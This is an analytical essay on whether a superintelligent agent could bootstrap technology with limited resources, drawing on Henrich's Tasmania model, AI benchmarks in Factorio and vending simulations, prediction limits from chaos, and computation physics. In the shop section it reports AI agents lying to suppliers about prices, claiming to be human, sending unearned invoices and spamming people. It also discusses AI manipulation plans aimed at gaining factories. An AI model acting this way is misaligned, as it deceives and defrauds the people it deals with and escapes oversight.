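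Sir John Franklin's much larger expedition sailed from England in May 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, and 129 men went into the Arctic on its two ships. Sea ice trapped the ships off King William Island in September 1846. By April 1848 Franklin and 23 others had died, and the remaining 105 men abandoned the ships and set off south on foot. None survived. Hunger, scurvy and cold probably killed most of them, and researchers still argue about whether lead poisoning contributed. Inuit had lived in the region for centuries, using fur clothing, snow houses and a method of spearing seals at their breathing holes.

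Comparing Franklin's men with the Inuit exaggerates how much knowledge alone would have helped them. Inuit families lived in small groups and moved with the game. A hundred and five men arriving together, many of them already ill, might have starved even if they had all been expert seal hunters. A collection of cases about lost explorers also leaves out the Europeans who coped. The cases are therefore good evidence that inherited knowledge can decide whether intelligent people live or die, but not of how often it does.

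### Tasmania

Explorers lose their culture's help suddenly, but Henrich's other main case is a whole society that seems to have lost tools over thousands of years. People walked to Tasmania across a land bridge about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

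The clearest evidence of loss comes from bone tools. Seven thousand years ago, stone tools at Rocky Cape in Tasmania outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1. By four thousand years ago the ratio was 15 to 1, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared from the record. Stone tools, meanwhile, got slightly finer. Henrich wanted to explain why complicated skills would decay while simple ones held steady or improved. His model assumes that human cognitive abilities are the same everywhere, so it does not attribute the loss to the Tasmanians being less intelligent than their neighbours.

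In the model, *N* people each try to copy whoever is most skilled at some craft, such as making nets. They copy imperfectly. Each learner's resulting skill comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The peak of the curve lies a distance α below the skill of the person they copied, and β measures how widely the results spread. Most learners therefore end up worse than the master, but a few do better through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

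Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term is the loss from bad copying. The second is the gain from picking the best person to copy, and it rises with *N* because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. Skill improves only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires

*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577).

A complex skill with α = 8 and β = 1 needs about 1,670 learners to keep improving, while a simple one with α = 5 and β = 1 needs only 83 (values of α and β chosen here for illustration). If the pool falls from 4,000 to 800, the change per generation in the complex skill goes from +0.87 to −0.74. The simple skill still improves, though more slowly. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners. He starts with the 4,000 inhabitants at European contact, then leaves out children, older people and half of the remaining adults, because men and women did different work.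 Before the sea rose, Tasmanians had belonged to a much bigger network that included southern Australia.

Critics have objected to both the data and the model. Part of the dispute about the data concerns fish bones, which are common in Tasmanian deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and disappear by about 3,800 years ago. This suggests that the Tasmanians forgot how to fish, but the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing because the Tasmanians lacked many other tools that their neighbours had.

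Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up some technologies for good reasons. They suggest that grease and ochre on the skin kept out the cold better than clothes did, or that seals and seabirds made fishing a waste of effort. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder but has similar winds, vegetation and prey. Its people fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes from skins and hunted with bows. Making one kind of bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a good reply to explanations based on climate, but comparing two places can't establish that population size made the difference.

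The model's assumptions are easier to criticize. It assumes that everyone correctly identifies the most skilled person and learns from them, but Tasmania is four-fifths the size of Ireland, and a young net-maker there probably knew only a handful of teachers. Henrich considers the possibility that people often learn from their parents instead, and shows that if learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, skill changes *p* times as fast but the critical population stays the same. This result covers learning from parents, but not learners who have never met the best net-maker on the island. Later critics have concluded that such models link population size to complex technology only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

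So Tasmania is weak evidence for any precise claim about how many people a technology needs. These objections don't undermine the more modest claim that people learn most of what they know about making things from others, and that a hard skill can disappear if too few people learn it well.

### From lost skills to superintelligence

The explorers and the Tasmanians support a wider argument that human power depends on accumulated culture. People who inherit techniques suited to a place live comfortably where others about as intelligent starve, so the difference must come from culture rather than intelligence. Chollet makes a similar argument with his example of a child in the jungle, as does Cegłowski when he complains that people who fear AI credit individual minds with what a whole civilisation does.

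The argument is sound as an account of differences between human groups, but it holds intelligence constant, so it can't measure how much difference intelligence makes. Similarly, if every farm in a county had the same soil, soil would explain none of the differences in their harvests, even though it affects how well wheat grows. Yudkowsky's observation that human minds differ little from one another applies to Henrich's evidence too, so the Burke and Franklin expeditions didn't test what a far better mind could do.

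Chimpanzees are a better test of the claim that culture matters rather than intelligence. They live in groups and learn from one another, yet their tools have stayed very simple, and chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn trades such as carpentry. A species apparently needs some minimum cognitive ability before its culture can build on itself. This is close to Bostrom's view that a small cognitive change gave humans their dominance. The chimpanzee evidence refutes the claim that intelligence doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that another threshold lies above the human level or how much a further increase in intelligence would add.

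In Henrich's equation, α depends partly on how difficult a skill is and partly on how well learners work out what the master is doing. If better learners halve α for the complex skill, from 8 to 4, the population needed to keep the skill improving falls from about 1,670 to 31. Multiplying the population by ten adds only about 2.3 to the change per generation, because the equation contains the logarithm of *N*. Culture may matter so much to humans partly because we are rather poor at copying and need large populations to compensate.

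A superintelligence with perfect memory and no fixed lifespan would not have to copy skills from an older generation. In Henrich's terms, both α and β would be zero, so it would never lose a skill. But it would also not benefit from lucky copying errors, which Henrich thinks account for much of technological progress, together with occasional experiments. All its improvements would have to come from its own reasoning and experiments.

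How quickly a superintelligent agent could rediscover a technique would depend on the feedback it got. If each of the 14 steps in making a Fuegian arrow can be done in four ways, only one of which works, there are about 268 million combinations. A castaway who can judge only whether the finished arrow flies well might have to try most of them, which is impractical, but one who can check each step separately needs at most 56 trials. A society can work through such a problem over generations by keeping whatever happens to help. An individual that understands why an attempt failed can go much faster, though each trial still uses up wood and takes an afternoon.

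### Building a factory in a game

Researchers can observe how AI agents bootstrap an industry in the computer game *Factorio*. The player starts in a wilderness that contains ore, coal and water, and builds machines that make better machines until a factory can launch a rocket. A launch takes about ten million units of raw material. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) connects the game to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model writes a short program, the game runs it, and the model reads the result or error message before writing the next one.

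The first version had two tests. In "lab-play", a model got all the parts it needed and had to build a production line for one of 24 items within 128 steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average success rate of 21.9%. GPT-4o averaged 16.6%, and GPT-4o-Mini, the weakest of the six models, averaged 5.2%. In "open-play", a model had to build the largest possible factory in 5,000 steps, and its score was based on the value of everything it produced. Claude's median score over eight runs was 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama-3.3-70B.

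Claude did better partly because it was the only model that consistently spent resources on research. That slowed it down at first, but around step 3,000 it began using electric mining drills, and its score rose from roughly 200,000 to 300,000. This was bootstrapping on a small scale, and Claude was still nowhere near building a rocket. Even the best models had trouble coordinating more than six machines when a product had more than three ingredients.

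Agents could succeed despite making many mistakes. In successful lab-play runs, 56% of the steps produced an error from which the agent recovered. The agents could usually fix a badly written command, but they were poor at working out why a whole factory had stopped. They often checked that every machine worked without checking whether the machines were connected in the right order, which is the same difficulty as finding the bad step in the arrow. GPT-4o once misused a command in the same way for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time. Gemini-2 made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps, for no apparent purpose.

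These models date from around 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores don't show what a 2026 agent could build. Hopkins and colleagues had expanded lab-play to 33 tasks by the time they presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025. The failures still show that an agent can know every recipe in the game and be unable to run a factory.

Minecraft, a game of digging and crafting, is a harder test of learning from nothing. DreamerV3, a program described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in the game without watching any human play. It starts each game with nothing and has to obtain wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, and dig for the diamond with an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 learns a model of how the game responds to its actions and practises inside that model, so it can learn more from each real attempt. It reached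 diamonds within 100 million game steps.

DreamerV3's success is impressive because it started without the chemistry and engineering that a language model has read about. But it had two kinds of help that a castaway doesn't get. It received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, so it could learn to obtain sticks long before it learned what to do with them. And when it died, it started again in a new world. Burke and Wills had one attempt, and the first sign they had of a problem with the nardoo was their own growing weakness.

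Game designers also settle in advance the question behind step 2 of the castaway argument, whether any sequence of actions leads to greater means. The designers of *Factorio* made sure that one always does, and Hopkins and colleagues checked that each stage on the way to a rocket was achievable from the one before. Furnaces in the game never crack, every lump of iron ore is identical, and a working machine keeps working as long as it has fuel and materials. Real production chains have no such guarantees. A perfect score in *Factorio* would be good evidence that an agent could plan and correct its mistakes over thousands of steps, but it would not be evidence about whether an island contains a route from stone tools to a radio.

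### Running a shop

Several groups have tested whether AI agents can turn a little money into more. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run is very long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went into what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops, and they rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when a model's working memory filled up, so a bigger memory would probably not have prevented them.

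Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than its predecessor. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year, but the game ends early if it fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. The best score has risen by about $822 a month as new models have come out.

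*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, late September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000. If that is right, even the leading model made only about a quarter of what is possible with the same vending machine and the same $500.

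Some of the agents' profits came from dishonest bargaining. Opus 5.5, for instance, told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices had been about a fifth lower than they actually were. Lying about prices can be profitable in a market, but it would not help on an uninhabited island.

Like *Factorio*, the simulation guarantees something that a real environment may not, in this case customers. The number who come to the vending machine depends on the weather, the season and the price. An agent that stocks the right drinks will sell them without having to persuade strangers that its business deserves attention.

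Real customers cause AI agents more trouble than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money at first. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that staff talked the agent into steep discounts and that it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In December 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* put Claude in charge of a kiosk in its offices with $1,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

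The second phase of Project Vend went better than the first. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the organisers introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the cleverer model and how much from its better equipment.

Andon Labs has since given far more resources to an agent called Luna, which runs a shop in San Francisco with $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so Luna's capital would cover about 13 months' rent if it spent nothing on stock or wages. If the shop succeeds, it will be evidence that an AI can manage a business when people supply the premises, money and physical labor.

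Agents that have to find their own customers have done much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue. One sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the models chose to sleep for most of the time. Together they spent about $360 on real-world transactions, and running them cost about $2,800 more.

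Seventy-two hours is very little time to start a business, and Bottleneck Labs did not report how people would have done under the same conditions. But Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AIs invent their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world, provides similar evidence. The fifteen businesses it lists, which offer things such as funeral programmes, translations and calls from Santa, had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total. These agents had the internet, a bank balance and many potential customers, so they did not lack means in the way a castaway does. They struggled to find buyers, which the vending machine simulation had supplied.

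## How much can be learned from little data

A castaway who wants iron has to find out what her island contains and how its materials behave. If a superintelligence in her position could work most of this out from a few observations, the lack of a laboratory would matter much less. The best-known claim that a superintelligence could learn so much from so little data comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

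### A webcam and an apple

In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 notice stars changing brightness, one star each second. The changes encode a picture of 4,194,304 bits, and another picture arrives every ten years. From the first two, scientists infer that the pictures show objects moving in five-dimensional space. The third shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major correction to the theory. By the fifth, the scientists can predict nearly everything they will see.

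Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be actively considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. A single frame might be enough if it also showed how a blade of grass bends. He does not claim that the superintelligence would have confirmed the theory by then, and he allows that it might rank Newton's theory higher.

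Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data contains a finite amount of information. On average, each additional bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a repeated message adds nothing. Even within these limits, ten bits can narrow 1,024 equally likely hypotheses down to one, and each picture in the story has four million bits. Yudkowsky's ideal learner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives shorter programs a higher initial probability, and then updates on the data. This would require infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data that efficiently.

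Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory from the outset, so it includes general relativity before the webcam is switched on. The claim about the apple is therefore interesting only if the three frames make general relativity probable enough, relative to its countless rivals, for an agent to use it.

The story's ending also gives less support than its beginning to the idea that thought alone is enough. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings in another universe, and the people of Earth secretly gain control of machines there by reading the senders' physics papers and having the senders' laboratories make proteins for them. Even after half a billion years of thinking, the people of Earth still needed the senders' experiments and laboratories.

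### What three frames leave open

The computational physicist titotal replied to Yudkowsky in a 2023 blog post. He interprets the claim strongly, to mean that the superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability from one picture of an apple and one of grass. He notes that Yudkowsky might mean only that it would invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but he doesn't count that as a deduction.

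The frames contain a good deal of information. If the apple turns slightly between two of them, the markings near its middle shift further than those near its rim. Some markings disappear around one side while others appear on the other. From this, an intelligent viewer could infer that the flat image shows a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that the apple's speed is changing. Further frames mostly confirm that the acceleration is constant, so the hundredth adds almost nothing.

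None of this shows that masses attract each other, the central idea of Newton's theory. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly drift together, so to a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, the video is, if anything, evidence against mutual attraction. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each accelerate towards the other at only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal gives a figure ten times smaller, but a webcam couldn't detect either acceleration.) During a one-second fall, each apple would move sideways by about a tenth of the width of an atom, and a gentle breeze would push it several billion times as hard as the other apple's gravity.

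Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, using heavy lead balls and a rod hanging from a wire. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. titotal argues that an experimenter has to isolate one influence from all the others, and that someone filming fruit would not do this by accident.

Many other theories fit the frames. The ground might pull everything down with a constant force, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple and whose centre is millions of times further away than anything in view. The video gives no reason to believe in such an object. It also can't show that gravity weakens with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts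 in ten million over a fall of one metre.

General relativity is harder still to pick out, because near the Earth's surface its predictions are almost the same as Newton's. Astronomers found differences in the orbit of Mercury, which turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight passing close to the Sun, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds. The apple video shows neither effect. titotal then reveals that his own apple and grass pictures came from computer graphics whose code contained no theory of gravity, so no viewer could have deduced the true theory of gravity from them.

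The weakest part of his reply is the assumption that Newton's theory is much simpler than Einstein's. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and Einstein's equation is very short in the language of curved geometry. An agent that already knew that light has the same speed for every observer would have a good reason to prefer Einstein's theory. But three frames of an apple don't include a measurement of the speed of light, and a constant downward pull is shorter to describe than either theory in almost any language. Under Solomonoff induction, each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so if general relativity takes 50 more bits to write than a constant pull, it starts out about a quadrillion times less probable.

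### Theories that predict the same data

Bayes' rule shows why more thinking can't remove that gap. For two hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂ and some data *D*,

P(*H*₁|*D*) / P(*H*₂|*D*) = [P(*D*|*H*₁) / P(*D*|*H*₂)] × [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)].

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after seeing the data. The last fraction is the odds beforehand, and the fraction in square brackets is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the data are equally probable under both, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose an agent initially favours a constant pull over Newton's law by 1,000 to 1. Both predict the same pixels, so the odds will still be 1,000 to 1 after three frames, or after three million from the same camera.

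Thinking helps in two ways. An agent may realise that one theory is simpler than it looked, or that two theories make different predictions about something nobody had thought to check. Someone still has to make the observation, which a castaway can do but an agent limited to watching a webcam cannot. If gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, a pendulum clock at the top of a 1,000-metre mountain should lose about 14 seconds a day compared with one at sea level, or somewhat less because the mountain pulls on it too. If gravity is constant, it should lose none. The castaway could time the pendulum against the stars, which return to the same positions every 23 hours and 56 minutes. If she finds the loss, and it was 50,000 times as probable under Newton's law as under a constant pull, the odds go from 1,000 to 1 against Newton's law to 50 to 1 in its favour.

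The same rule limits what a castaway can learn from physics she already knows. Islands with and without copper in their hills obey the same laws, so knowing those laws perfectly doesn't tell her which kind she is on. Geology would help her guess from the shape of the coast and the colour of the rocks, but to find out she has to walk up the hill and look.

### Why some predictions run out

Even an agent with the right theory and good measurements can't predict everything. Heninger and Johnson base their case on chaos, the property of some systems that small errors grow exponentially. If the error in measuring such a system is δ at the start, then after a time *t* it is roughly δe^(λ*t*). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. This happens at the prediction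 horizon

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with measurement precision. Measuring a million times more precisely makes δ a million times smaller, but it adds only ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so each millionfold improvement adds about 20 days.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example simple enough to do by hand. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them at constant speed. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 centimetres wide. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes a part of it that faces a slightly different way, and its new direction is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time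 it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5*d*.

Every bounce multiplies the error by five or more. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width would not help much, because quantum mechanics then makes its velocity less certain.

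Someone who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times better and adds about nine more. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with excellent cameras might predict better than people after eight bounces, but it would also fail soon after the twelfth.

Weather is the standard example outside games. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than a guess based on the historical climate. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how this happens in conventional simulations. A tiny disturbance grows quickly where air is rising and moisture is condensing, then spreads outwards and affects even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

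The atmosphere may be even less predictable than the formula for *T* implies. Under that formula, a forecaster can extend the horizon as far as she likes if she can keep reducing the initial error. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) discusses evidence that some fluids have a fixed horizon that no reduction in the error can lengthen. Such a limit can arise because small eddies change faster than large ones, so observing smaller eddies extends the forecast by less each time. Suppose that observing eddies half as wide gains one day, halving the width again gains half a day, then a quarter, and so on. The total gain never reaches two days, however many times she halves the width.

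*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) adds a limit from logic, which is that no single method lets a program compute, for every system, how far ahead it can predict. A particular case may still be easy, as the pinball calculation shows.

Much about a chaotic system can still be predictable. Nobody can forecast rain on a given afternoon next year, but a castaway who keeps records will learn when the rainy season starts. Heninger and Johnson expect a superintelligence to be better than people at finding such statistical patterns, but warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

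### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players can keep a ball in play for a very long time without predicting 12 bounces. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the disks. Heninger notes this and takes it as confirmation that chaos limits what players can do. Critics in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* take it as a refutation, because the calculation is about prediction, while the players control the ball.

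One commenter gives the example of tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor. The hot gas inside is unstable and would escape within milliseconds, but fast automatic controls hold it in place without much intelligence. In the commenter's view, quick reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to forecast also allows a small push at the right moment to have a large effect.

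The critics are right that tight limits on prediction don't imply tight limits on achievement. Engineers can build working plumbing without knowing the path of any drop of water in a turbulent pipe. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce and put it back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to half a millimetre before each correction and never get much larger, so the player could keep the ball on course indefinitely without atomic precision or any forecast beyond the next disk.

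The player has to keep nudging the ball, however. If the nudges stop, the error reaches 2.5 millimetres after two bounces, more than a centimetre after three, and six centimetres after four. AI Impacts, the research group that published the pinball essay, says in *Chaos in Humans* (2023) that, in general, a controller must be able to send the system the same kind of signal as the disturbances it is correcting, and must do so before the error grows much. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also from the group, applies this to weather. People can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but to control it they would have to adjust the inputs every day.

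This rules out some plans that writers have attributed to superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one such plan in order to reject it. A confined AI makes a single remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, and a long chain of consequences ends with the AI having its own factories. The AI has no contact with events after the remark, so it can't correct anything that goes wrong. A plan in which it keeps talking to people and adjusts to their replies does not have that problem.

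The castaway can't throw a bottle skilfully enough for it to reach a particular harbour a thousand miles away, because waves and eddies will amplify any error in the throw. In a boat with a sail and rudder, she can correct her course every hour, provided she can tell where she is. Steering can therefore replace foresight, but only if she has equipment, which she would have to make herself. The tokamak already has magnets and sensors, and the critics' suggestions for beating a pinball machine include dragging the ball with an electromagnet and opening the back of the cabinet.

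### Waiting for experiments

The delay that Kelly pointed to in his criticism of thinkism is worst when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a project needs *n* experiments in sequence, each lasting *e* days, with *h* days of human thinking after each one. An agent that thinks *s* times as fast as a human finishes in

*n*(*e* + *h*/*s*) days.

People who run 40 week-long experiments, one at a time, and think for a month after each need 1,480 days, or about four years. An agent that thinks 10,000 times as fast needs just over 280 days, about a fifth of the time. Thinking even faster cannot bring the total below the 280 days that the experiments take. To finish sooner, the agent has to run fewer experiments, choose shorter ones, or run several at once.

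In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would take a superintelligence some time but think the delay would probably not hinder it much. They argue that scientists have often worked out what was possible long before anyone could build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written, about a million billion bits, would fit in a cube of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He allowed 100 atoms for each bit, which he knew was enough because DNA uses only about 50. Storage technology has since moved a long way towards his figure. Yudkowsky and Soares think living things offer many other proofs of what matter can do, and that a much faster mind could exploit them far sooner than we have.

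Thinking faster may also reduce the number of experiments an agent needs. While it waits, the agent could learn all it can from the last result and design the next test so that any outcome would be informative. Human scientists rarely do this, and they often run a quick test because it is easier than thinking the problem through.

Feynman's example supports this case less than it seems to, because he showed that dense storage was possible but not how to make it. Engineers then spent over sixty years working that out, and they still haven't reached his figure. The storage element in a two-terabyte memory card holds one fifty-seventh of the data he described and is nearly five times as wide as his cube. Those years included both slow human thinking and building and testing equipment, and a superintelligence would mainly shorten the thinking.

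titotal expects an AI to get from the same information to the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not without the experiments. Existing data may simply not contain the answer, which is the sound part of Kelly's remark about particle colliders. The same problem arises with materials nobody has yet made, including many proposed nanoscale machines.

The delay can vary greatly between stages of a single project. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. The design is quick because biologists have already spent decades on the experiments behind it. An agent that didn't care about safety or approval could skip some of the testing, but not the manufacturing, and would run a larger risk that the product didn't work.

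Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore most convincing about fields with a rich literature and tests that take minutes. In fields where each test takes a season, a superintelligence would have to do without most of the tests, and whether it can depends on what the existing data contain.

### What the castaway can find out

The castaway is better placed to learn than the superintelligence at its webcam. She can see the whole sky, and she can pick things up, heat them, soak them, scratch one stone with another and compare two samples that differ in only one respect. From the top of a 1,000-metre mountain, she can estimate the size of the Earth from the horizon, which lies about one degree below level. She can then use the size of the Earth's shadow during a lunar eclipse to help work out the distance to the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as she is, and she could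 check that it falls towards the Earth about 1/3,600 as fast as an apple does, which matches Newton's inverse-square law. So even a castaway who had forgotten all her physics could recover Newtonian gravity without a telescope.

She would probably not get as far as confirming general relativity. The naked eye can separate points about 60 arcseconds apart, so Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century would take well over a century to become visible, even at best. Without instruments, her practical work would suffer too. She could judge a furnace's temperature roughly from its colour, but she couldn't see bacteria in her water or measure a trace of sulphur in her ore, so she would learn about the sulphur only when the iron crumbled under the hammer.

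If she arrives knowing modern science, nearly everything she still has to learn is local, such as which clay survives a furnace. Suppose there are three clays, four materials to mix into them and five ways of firing, which makes 60 combinations, and each firing takes three days. Testing one combination at a time would take 180 days. If she fires all 12 mixtures together, she needs only five firings, or 15 days, which saves months without her having to think any faster. Knowledge of ceramics might also let her rule out most of the 60 combinations before the first firing.

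A farmer can sow twenty small plots side by side and compare them at the end of one season. But if she wants to breed a better grain, each year's seed has to come from the previous year's best plants. With one harvest a year and forty years to live, she gets at most forty rounds of selection.

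## How far an agent can improve on fixed hardware and energy

An agent that runs on a computer can work on its own program even when its hardware and energy are fixed. Suppose an AI is stranded on the island with one computer and a solar panel that supplies a steady 200 watts. It can't make new chips, because that would take an industry it doesn't have. But it could rewrite its software, use the better software to look for further improvements, and continue for years. Physics puts a firm limit on how much computing 200 watts can ever provide. It is harder to say how much more an agent could do with the same amount of computing, and economists still disagree about it.

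### What 200 watts could compute

To erase a bit is to reset it to 0 whatever its value was before. The laws of physics do not let the old value simply vanish. Unless the computer keeps a copy, the information passes into the random motion of nearby molecules and warms them. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, credits the physicist Rolf Landauer with working out the cost. Erasing one bit gives off at least

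*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. On a warm day, at 300 kelvin, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. John von Neumann had guessed that every logical step costs this much, but Landauer showed that only steps that lose information do. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses nothing, because the result reveals what was there before.

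At Landauer's limit, 200 watts pays for about 7 × 10²² erasures a second. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, uses the same division, power over *kT* ln 2, to cap how much information any agent can process. (The paper goes on to derive language and logic from this cap, which is much more speculative.)

Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, says a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch one bit. That figure dates from 2017 and is roughly 3,500 times the limit. The gap is wider for whole calculations. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, is rated at about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, so 200 watts would power about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. By Takahashi's more realistic estimate, an operation on numbers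 of *N* bits loses about *N* log *N* bits, or 64 bits when *N* is 16. At Landauer's limit, 200 watts would therefore support about 10²¹ such operations a second, more than two million times the B200's rate at the same power.

The stranded AI will therefore reach the limits of its hardware long before it reaches those of thermodynamics. The sunlight on its panel could in principle power a far better computer, but better software can't turn the present chips into that computer. The chips use a fixed amount of energy for each operation, and software can change only which operations they run.

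A limit of 200 watts may be less restrictive than it sounds. Takahashi estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts. Such estimates are very rough, but if they are anywhere near right, a machine as efficient as a brain could do the thinking of twenty people on 200 watts.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Landauer's limit concerns heat. Two other bounds concern speed and memory, and they apply even to a computer that wastes no energy at all. The Margolus-Levitin theorem implies that a computer with average energy *E* can perform at most

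2*E*/π*ħ*

simple operations a second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. The Bekenstein bound says that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. In Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, this works out at about four million bits for a hydrogen atom.

Lloyd applies such limits to an imaginary computer that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and turns all its mass into energy for computing. This "ultimate laptop" could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second and store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd estimates the memory by counting the possible states of light confined to a litre, and the result is far lower than Bekenstein's bound allows. The laptop's memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, at a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin.

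Correcting errors would also be a serious problem, because the machine has to send each wrong bit into its surroundings as heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, Lloyd calculates, the laptop would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to correct the errors, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. A 200-watt panel would take 14 million years to collect the energy equivalent of the laptop's one-kilogram mass.

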